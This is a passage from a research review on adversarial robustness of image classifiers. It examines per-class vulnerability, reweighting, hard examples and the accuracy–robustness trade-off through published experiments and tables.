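Second, they stopped the training attacks from concentrating on a few wrong labels. They adjusted the synthetic images so that the features most sensitive to perturbation did not favour particular classes, and they changed the attack to spread its targets more evenly.

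The table gives the accuracy of the worst CIFAR-10 class before and after each change. The figures for Benz and colleagues are approximate because they come from rounded gaps between the worst class and the average. The last two rows compare the full FERD method with DFHL, the best earlier method under AutoAttack.

| Change | Clean accuracy, worst class | Robust accuracy, worst class | Attack success rate |
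|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights, Benz and colleagues | 49% → 65% | 18% → 25% | 63% → 61% |
| More images for weak classes, FERD under PGD | 63.8% → 68.2% | 34.6% → 38.6% | 46% → 43% |
| Adjusted images and spread targets, FERD under PGD | 62.7% → 68.2% | 36.2% → 38.6% | 42% → 43% |
| DFHL to FERD, ResNet-18 under AutoAttack | 58.6% → 68.2% | 18.5% → 19.6% | 68% → 71% |
| DFHL to FERD, MobileNet-V2 under AutoAttack | 50.6% → 66.8% | 13.7% → 20.1% | 73% → 70% |

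The last column can be calculated from the other two if the same class is worst with and without the attack. If a different class is worst under attack, the attack's true success rate on that class is higher than the one shown.

Clean and robust accuracy improved together in every row, but the attack success rate hardly changed. Most of the gain in robust accuracy therefore came directly from the higher clean accuracy, so the gain is weak evidence that reducing a class's ordinary errors also protects it from attack. In Benz and colleagues' case, the higher clean accuracy alone would have raised the worst class's robust accuracy from about 18% to 24%, and it actually rose to about 25%.

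The half-space formula predicts a larger benefit. If reweighting had only moved a flat boundary away from the class, lowering its clean error from 51% to 35% should have reduced the attack success rate from 63% to about 52%. The benefit may have been smaller because a network with a fixed capacity to resist attack has to spread it over more images of the class. The selection effect could also hide an improvement, because the newly correct images are probably close to the boundary and easy to attack. Comparing attack success on the images that both networks classified correctly would separate these possibilities.

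Reweighting also made the other classes easier to attack. In Benz and colleagues' experiment, average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%, and average robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%. The average attack success rate therefore rose from 38% to 46%. The gap in attack success between the worst class and the average narrowed mostly because the average got worse. By contrast, when FERD gave weak classes more images, average robust accuracy rose slightly, from 54.4% to 55.1%.

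Weighting can easily move clean errors from one class to another. In a more extreme experiment, Benz and colleagues gave cats 100 times the weight of other classes during standard training. Clean accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 94% to 57%, and overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. Accuracy on cats rose because the network applied the label "cat" much more readily, not because it had become better at telling cats from dogs.

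These results suggest that clean error and attack success can change separately. White backgrounds greatly reduced attack success on cats with only a small change in clean error, while reweighting did roughly the reverse. A common cause that reweighting leaves in place, such as similarity, fits this pattern better than a simple causal chain from clean error to vulnerability, which would not produce it.

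### When errors collapse into one class

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also used class similarity to set the weights, but measured it without a confusion matrix. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, they adversarially trained networks on four hyperspectral scenes. Hyperspectral images record light in many narrow wavelength bands, often including infrared, and classifiers use them to identify the crop or surface at each point on the ground.

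In two of the scenes, the networks gave most of the misclassified points, which came from many classes, the same label. This was "meadows" in an image of Pavia University and "untrained grapes" in one of the Salinas Valley. Attacks made the pattern stronger. In the Pavia scene, an especially large share of the errors came from bare soil. Zhang and colleagues did not see this pattern in either EuroSAT or SAT-4, two sets of ordinary satellite images.

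To measure similarity, they treated each class's average spectrum as a vector and calculated its angle to that of every other class. A small angle means two surfaces reflect light in similar proportions at each wavelength. Attacks reduced the average angle between meadows and the other classes from 65° to 50°, and for bare soil from 71° to 54°.

The attacked spectra therefore became more alike, but the average angles do not explain why the misclassified points were labeled as meadows. Bare soil started with a larger average angle than meadows, yet many of its points were still misclassified as meadows. A class can differ from most others and still be vulnerable to confusion with one, so the angle between each pair of classes would be more informative than an average.

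Class size is another possible reason for the collapse. Meadows and untrained grapes are the most common classes in their scenes. In Hu and colleagues' Gaussian model, making a classifier robust can move the boundary towards a rare class, so that more examples are misclassified as the common class. Comparing the hyperspectral and satellite datasets can't rule this out, because they differ in too many ways.

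Zhang and colleagues then divided the loss of each class by its average angle, which gives more weight to classes that resemble others. In the Houston scene, overall clean error fell from 7.5% to 6.0% and the success rate of AutoAttack fell from 70% to 68%. In the Pavia scene, clean error stayed at 2.9% and attack success fell from 25% to 22%. In the Washington scene, clean error fell from 11.9% to 2.9%, but attack success rose from 12% to 15%.

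A second term, based on class size and the share of errors that each class absorbs, improved the results further. With both terms, clean error and attack success fell in all three scenes, although clean error fell by less than one percentage point in Pavia. These results are averages over all classes, so they don't show whether bare soil became harder to attack.

### Training less on hard images

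Fairness methods give difficult classes more influence on training, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that difficult images should have less. They scored the difficulty of each training image by how often the network misclassified it during training. They left out either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attack in the table is adaptive auto attack with an L∞ budget of 8, which adjusts its starting points to the network.

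| Adversarial training on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.2% | 51.8% | 41% |
| All but the 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% | 43% |
| All but the 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% | 37% |

Leaving out hard images increased clean error but made the network harder to attack. The gain in robustness peaked when about 20% of the images were left out, and it was smaller at smaller attack budgets.

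Lee and colleagues explain this by extending Tsipras and colleagues' model. Normal images still have one strong feature and many weak ones. Hard images have the weak features, but in place of the strong one they have a "memorisation feature", which is strong on the training images but weak on new ones.

Adversarial training gives no weight to the weak features and divides it between the strong feature and the memorisation feature, in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard images. Adding hard images therefore shifts weight to the memorisation feature, which an attacker can reverse on new images. Lee and colleagues prove that this shift lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard images but raises clean accuracy on the hard ones.

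However, the proof depends on the classifier having a fixed bias towards one of the two labels, which is odd because the labels are equally common and mirror each other. If the bias is zero, the natural choice here, the formulas give the same accuracy however many hard images there are. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorems.

In one experiment, networks trained on only 10,000 images. Standard training worked about equally well with the easiest images (78.5% test accuracy) and the hardest (77.6%). Adversarial training on the easiest images gave 61.6% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy. On the hardest, it gave 19.9% and 8.7%, so the network did worse under attack than random guessing. This suggests the hard images contain features useful for ordinary classification but not for resisting attack.

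In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Robust accuracy fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%, so the correct labels had contributed almost nothing to robustness. Removing the images raised robust accuracy to 48.8%.

A third result is that an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on almost all of the 5,000 hardest images if they were in its training set and on none of them if they were not. This is less informative than it looks, because the images were selected as ones that networks tend to get wrong, so poor performance without training on them is expected.

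Removing images discards any useful information they contain, so Lee and colleagues propose softening their labels instead. Training normally pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. Their method lowers this target as difficulty increases, to 0.5 for the hardest CIFAR-10 image. Clean accuracy stayed at about 87%, while robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.0%. Softening every label equally, by about the same amount on average, had almost no effect on robust accuracy.

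The accuracies are averages over all classes, so it is unclear whether leaving out the hardest images helps or harms weak classes. If many of those images are cats, leaving them out might increase clean error on cats and widen the gap that fairness methods try to close. But if the network learns mainly features that attackers can reverse from those cat images, removing them could make the remaining cats less vulnerable. Measuring clean error and attack success for each class would settle the question.

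### Similarity and weak features compared

Lee and colleagues' results fit the weak-feature explanation for single images, but they don't rule out the similarity explanation. A cat photographed so that it looks like a dog would also be hard to classify, lack a strong feature for "cat" and add little to robustness.

The two explanations overlap because similar classes share their most obvious features. Ears, fur and four legs separate cats from trucks but not from dogs, so a network may need many weak features to tell cats from dogs. The coloured digits have the same ambiguity, because giving two digits the same background makes them more similar and also removes a strong feature that could have separated them.

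The explanations predict different results when the dog class is removed. If cats are weak mainly because of dogs, removing dogs should sharply reduce both clean error and attack success on cats. If cats lack strong features that separate them from any other animal, attacks should often still succeed by changing the label to another class. Tian and colleagues' results were mixed: 119 cats recovered after dogs were removed and 81 did not. These counts do not measure how much each cause matters, because a cat that resembles both dogs and frogs would also remain vulnerable.

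Comparing L∞ and L2 attacks would help more. In the simple feature model, spreading the same evidence over more features makes a class more vulnerable to L∞ attacks but not to L2 attacks, while moving two classes closer together makes both kinds of attack easier. An experiment could use coloured backgrounds to make one pair of digits differ by a single bright patch and another pair by a faint pattern over the whole image, with the strengths chosen to give equal clean error. If the faint pattern made only L∞ attacks easier, the difference would come from how thinly the evidence was spread, not from how often the network confused the digits.

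## Comparisons between whole models and between single images

On CIFAR-10, the classes that a network misclassifies most often are usually also the easiest to attack. Studies that compare whole networks disagree about whether less accurate networks are also easier to fool, partly because they measure robustness in different ways. Even if more accurate networks were clearly easier to fool, each network could still be most vulnerable on the classes it misclassifies most often.

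### Two studies with opposite results

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, compared eight ImageNet networks, from a version of AlexNet with 43.2% clean error to ResNet-152 with 25.1%. They chose ten training images from each of the 1,000 classes, using only images that every network classified correctly. For each image they computed a single direction that should lower the score of the correct class, then moved the image along it until the predicted label changed. They tried three ways of choosing the direction: the sign of the gradient, the raw gradient, and a direction that also raises the score of the most likely wrong class.

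Fooling the more accurate networks generally required larger perturbations, in both L2 and L∞. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the raw-gradient attack changed pixel values by at most 1 brightness level to fool VGG-16 (31.6% clean error) and by up to 9 to fool ResNet-152. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that accurate networks learn features that separate the classes better, which would improve both accuracy and robustness.

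*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reached the opposite conclusion in 2018 from 18 ImageNet networks, several of them the same as or close relatives of the earlier eight. It used validation images and mostly random target classes. For each image, it searched for the smallest successful perturbation with iterative attacks, a form of PGD for L∞ and Carlini and Wagner's attack for L2. AlexNet was now the most robust network. The study fitted this line, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

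L∞ perturbation ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(clean error).

Halving the clean error therefore lowers the perturbation by about 0.02. The line gives a perturbation of 0.038 for AlexNet, which has a clean error of 43.1% in this study, and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate network, which has a clean error of 17.3%.

The line is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks, because it covers only the six networks on the "Pareto frontier", those that no other network beats on both accuracy and robustness. A line through such networks has to slope downwards, because a network that was both less accurate and less robust than another would not be on the frontier. MobileNet-0.50-160, which is off the frontier, had a clean accuracy close to AlexNet's (59.1% against 56.9%) but was one of the easiest networks to fool. The line also can't continue far, since at about 88% accuracy the perturbation needed to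 fool a network would reach zero.

The two studies still disagree about individual networks. Rozsa and colleagues found the ResNets most robust, while the later study ranked AlexNet first. Misclassified images can't explain this, because the later study found the same trend on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

The attacks are a more likely reason. Like Sutton and colleagues' attack, the 2016 attacks followed a straight line, which can miss a nearby boundary and make a network look more robust than it is. An iterative attack can change direction as it goes, so the 2018 distances are probably closer to the true ones. The 2018 study also found that its single-step targeted attack succeeded less often as the step grew, which suggests that a single direction is unreliable over longer distances.

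The choice of images and targets may matter too. Rozsa and colleagues used training images, which may lie further from the boundary than new images do if the network fits its training data closely. A random target class can be much further away than the nearest wrong class. The 2018 study found a similar trade-off with the least likely class as the target, but that class is usually far away too.

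The later study divided each L2 distance by the number of pixels to allow for different image sizes. This makes networks with larger inputs look less robust, because the L2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels when every pixel changes by the same amount. The L∞ results don't have this problem.

Consistent with the other studies on this point, the 2018 study found that deeper networks within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families were usually more accurate and slightly more robust in L∞. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness appeared mainly across families.

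### Thousands of architectures with the same training

Networks from different families also differ in how they were trained. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) avoided this difference by attacking 6,466 small networks from NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of networks that were all trained the same way. The designs differ only in the operations that connect four points inside a repeated block.

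They compared the networks' rankings by clean accuracy and by accuracy under attack using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of network pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. The rankings under attack depended on both the attack and its budget. With a very small budget, the two rankings will agree simply because accuracy under attack is almost the same as clean accuracy.

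Jung and colleagues used a program to search for the network design with the highest clean accuracy, then for the one with the highest accuracy under a single-step attack. The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 over 100 searches, with an L∞ budget of 1 brightness level. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under APGD |
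|---|---|---|---|
| Search for clean accuracy | 94.7% | 41.2% | 18.7% |
| Search for single-step robustness | 93.9% | 48.3% | 23.2% |
| Best network for each column | 94.7% | 58.9% | 54.0% |

APGD succeeded on about 80% of the images that the networks from the first search had classified correctly. Against the network that best resisted APGD, the success rate can't have been more than 43%, since no network had more than 94.7% clean accuracy. The most accurate designs were therefore far from the most robust, though the most robust one may have had much lower clean accuracy.

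This does not mean that accuracy and robustness always conflict. Networks with more parameters were generally more robust, but among 408 networks with the same number of parameters, average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%. Jung and colleagues could make the most accurate design more robust by replacing a single operation, though it lost some clean accuracy.

### What changes when the set of models is larger

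In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet models and found a positive rank correlation between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness. They note that this contradicts the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proposed. Their robustness score is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly one minus the attack success rate, so the correlation is not simply a result of counting clean errors in both measures. The score combines a single-step attack and 10-step PGD, both limited to changes of at most 8 brightness levels.

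Hesse and colleagues also repeated several earlier comparisons, using sets of models similar to the original ones. They reproduced most of the earlier findings, even where results differed for the full set of models, so the result can depend on which models are compared. They did not repeat the 2016 or 2018 comparison of accuracy and robustness.

Their matched groups of models show why that choice matters. Each row below compares similar models before and after one change.

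| Change | Clean accuracy | Robustness score | Score under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| Modern training recipe, 600 passes over the data | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| First training without labels, then fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
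| Model trained on images and text | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

Adversarial training made models less accurate and more robust, while training on images and text made them worse on both measures. A correlation across all 326 models mixes these effects, and its sign depends partly on how many models of each kind the collection contains. Model size could also affect the correlation, because larger models tended to be more accurate and more robust.

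The second row suggests that the main robustness score is sometimes too generous. The modern training recipe raised it almost as much as adversarial training did, but AutoAttack still defeated nearly all of those models. Much of the apparent gain must have come from weaker attacks failing to find perturbations that existed. (The two score columns aren't directly comparable, since adversarially trained models do better under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger test. The budgets may differ.)

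Hesse and colleagues report that their statistically significant conclusions held under AutoAttack. However, the average score under that attack was only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the ranking depends largely on small differences between models that are nearly all easy to fool. I would therefore take the positive correlation as good evidence against a universal trade-off, but weak evidence that making a model more accurate also makes it harder to attack.

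Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*, still argue that the trade-off is unavoidable. As they trained three network designs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose while accuracy under six attacks generally fell. By analogy with quantum mechanics, they scale the loss so that its square adds up to one over all inputs. They then derive that the spread of the loss over the inputs, multiplied by a measure of how sharply the loss changes, is at least 1/2.

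That limit applies to any suitably smooth function scaled in this way, including the loss of an inaccurate network. The spread of the loss also differs from the error rate, since a network's loss can be tightly concentrated around a high value. The experiments support a trade-off better than the theorem does, but they cover only standard training of a few networks on small images.

### How the two patterns can hold at once

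The following table is an illustration with invented numbers. Both models classify the same three classes, with equally many images in each.

| Class | Model A, clean error | Model A, attack success | Model B, clean error | Model B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Bird | 5% | 70% | 16% | 30% |
| Cat | 11% | 80% | 28% | 45% |
| All images | 6% | 70% | 18% | 31% |

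Within each model, the classes with more clean errors are easier to attack, and the correlation is above 0.97. But model A is more accurate than model B and more than twice as easy to attack. If we pool all six pairs of class figures, the correlation becomes −0.34. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

This can happen because models and classes differ for different reasons. Adversarial training can make every class harder to attack and add clean errors, which produces the difference between A and B. Cats can still be harder to classify than trucks in both models, because they resemble other animals or lack a strong feature. A comparison of averages uses only the bottom row, which would barely change if trucks and cats swapped attack success rates within each model.

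For the same reason, the positive correlation in *Beyond Accuracy* does not support the link between classes. Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate models had smaller differences between classes on clean images, but the paper's robustness score averages over all classes.

Jung and colleagues' data could show both patterns in the same networks. They published a confusion matrix for every network, attack and budget, which gives the clean and robust error of each class. One could estimate attack success from these errors and correlate it with clean error, first across the ten classes of each network and then across all 6,466 networks. The smaller budgets would be most useful, because the networks had standard training, so strong attacks at a budget of 8 would leave little room for differences.

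### Confidence and distance for single images

For a single image, a perfect attack succeeds exactly when the decision boundary lies within the attack's budget. Measuring the distance to the boundary requires running an attack, so it would be useful to predict it from the network's output on the clean image. Confidence, the obvious candidate, only partly predicts this distance.

Let m(x) be the lead of the correct class's raw score over its nearest rival's. If this lead shrinks at a steady rate as the image moves towards the boundary, the smallest L2 perturbation is about

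d(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂.

The numerator is the network's confidence, measured in raw scores, and the denominator is how fast a perturbation can reduce it. For an L∞ budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

Suppose a network assigns 90% to the correct class and 10% to a single rival for both an image of a truck and an image of a cat. The correct class's logit then leads the rival's by ln 9, or about 2.2, in both cases. If that lead falls by 2 per unit of L2 distance for the truck and by 6 for the cat, the decision boundary is 1.1 away from the truck but only 0.37 from the cat. An attack with a budget of 0.5 can then change the prediction for the cat but not for the truck.

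This estimate is most reliable for small perturbations, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Similarly, Jung and colleagues ranked networks by how strongly their outputs respond to small input changes, and found that the ranking predicted robustness well under the single-step attack and other attacks with small budgets, but not under attacks with larger budgets.

Raw scores also have different scales in different networks. In one test, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* counted an attack as successful only if the target class led by 40 in raw score. Attacks on MobileNet-0.50-160 then almost always failed, although it was one of the easiest networks to fool when any lead counted. Comparisons at equal confidence therefore make most sense within one network.

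Ford and colleagues came close to testing such predictions in their single-image experiments on noise, but they measured how a network handles noisy copies of an image, not how confident it is on the clean image.

Nayak and colleagues instead asked whether an image's distance to the decision boundary predicts how hard it is to attack. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared each image's estimated L2 distance with the number of steps that PGD or another iterative attack, DeepFool, needed to change its predicted label. The correlation was low, and images at similar distances could take very different numbers of steps. They conclude that distance alone is not enough to measure vulnerability.

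That conclusion depends on what vulnerability means. The number of steps measures how hard a particular search has to work, which can be a lot even when the boundary is nearby if the path to it is curved, but it doesn't affect the size of the smallest perturbation that would succeed. The distances were also estimated from attacks, so some of the scatter may be measurement error. The result matters for attackers limited to a few steps, but it does not show that two images at the same true distance differ in vulnerability to a perfect attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size.

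### Comparing classes at equal confidence

If cats are easier to attack than trucks only because the network classifies them with less confidence, cat and truck images with the same lead should be about equally easy to attack. If the cats are still easier, the same perturbation must reduce their lead faster, which would be expected if the network used weaker features to classify them. Matching images by their true distance to the decision boundary could not test this, because images at equal distance are equally vulnerable by definition.

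Confidence may explain some of the differences. Deer were easier to attack than their clean error would suggest, and they were also among the classes for which Tian and colleagues' networks most often gave several labels similar probabilities. Many deer images may have been classified correctly by only a narrow margin, which clean error does not measure.

Tian and colleagues report attack success for whole classes, as do Nayak and colleagues in their comparison of cats and automobiles. Neither result shows whether the gap between classes would remain if confidence were equal, so I consider the question open.

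The test is to group one network's correctly classified images by their lead and compare the attack success rates of the classes within each group. The attack should work on the raw scores, because gradients can vanish on very confident images and make those images seem safer than they are. But CIFAR-10's test set is rather small for this. With ten groups, each class would have at most about 100 images per group, and a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fewer groups, or a statistical model that uses all the images at once, would give a more precise answer.
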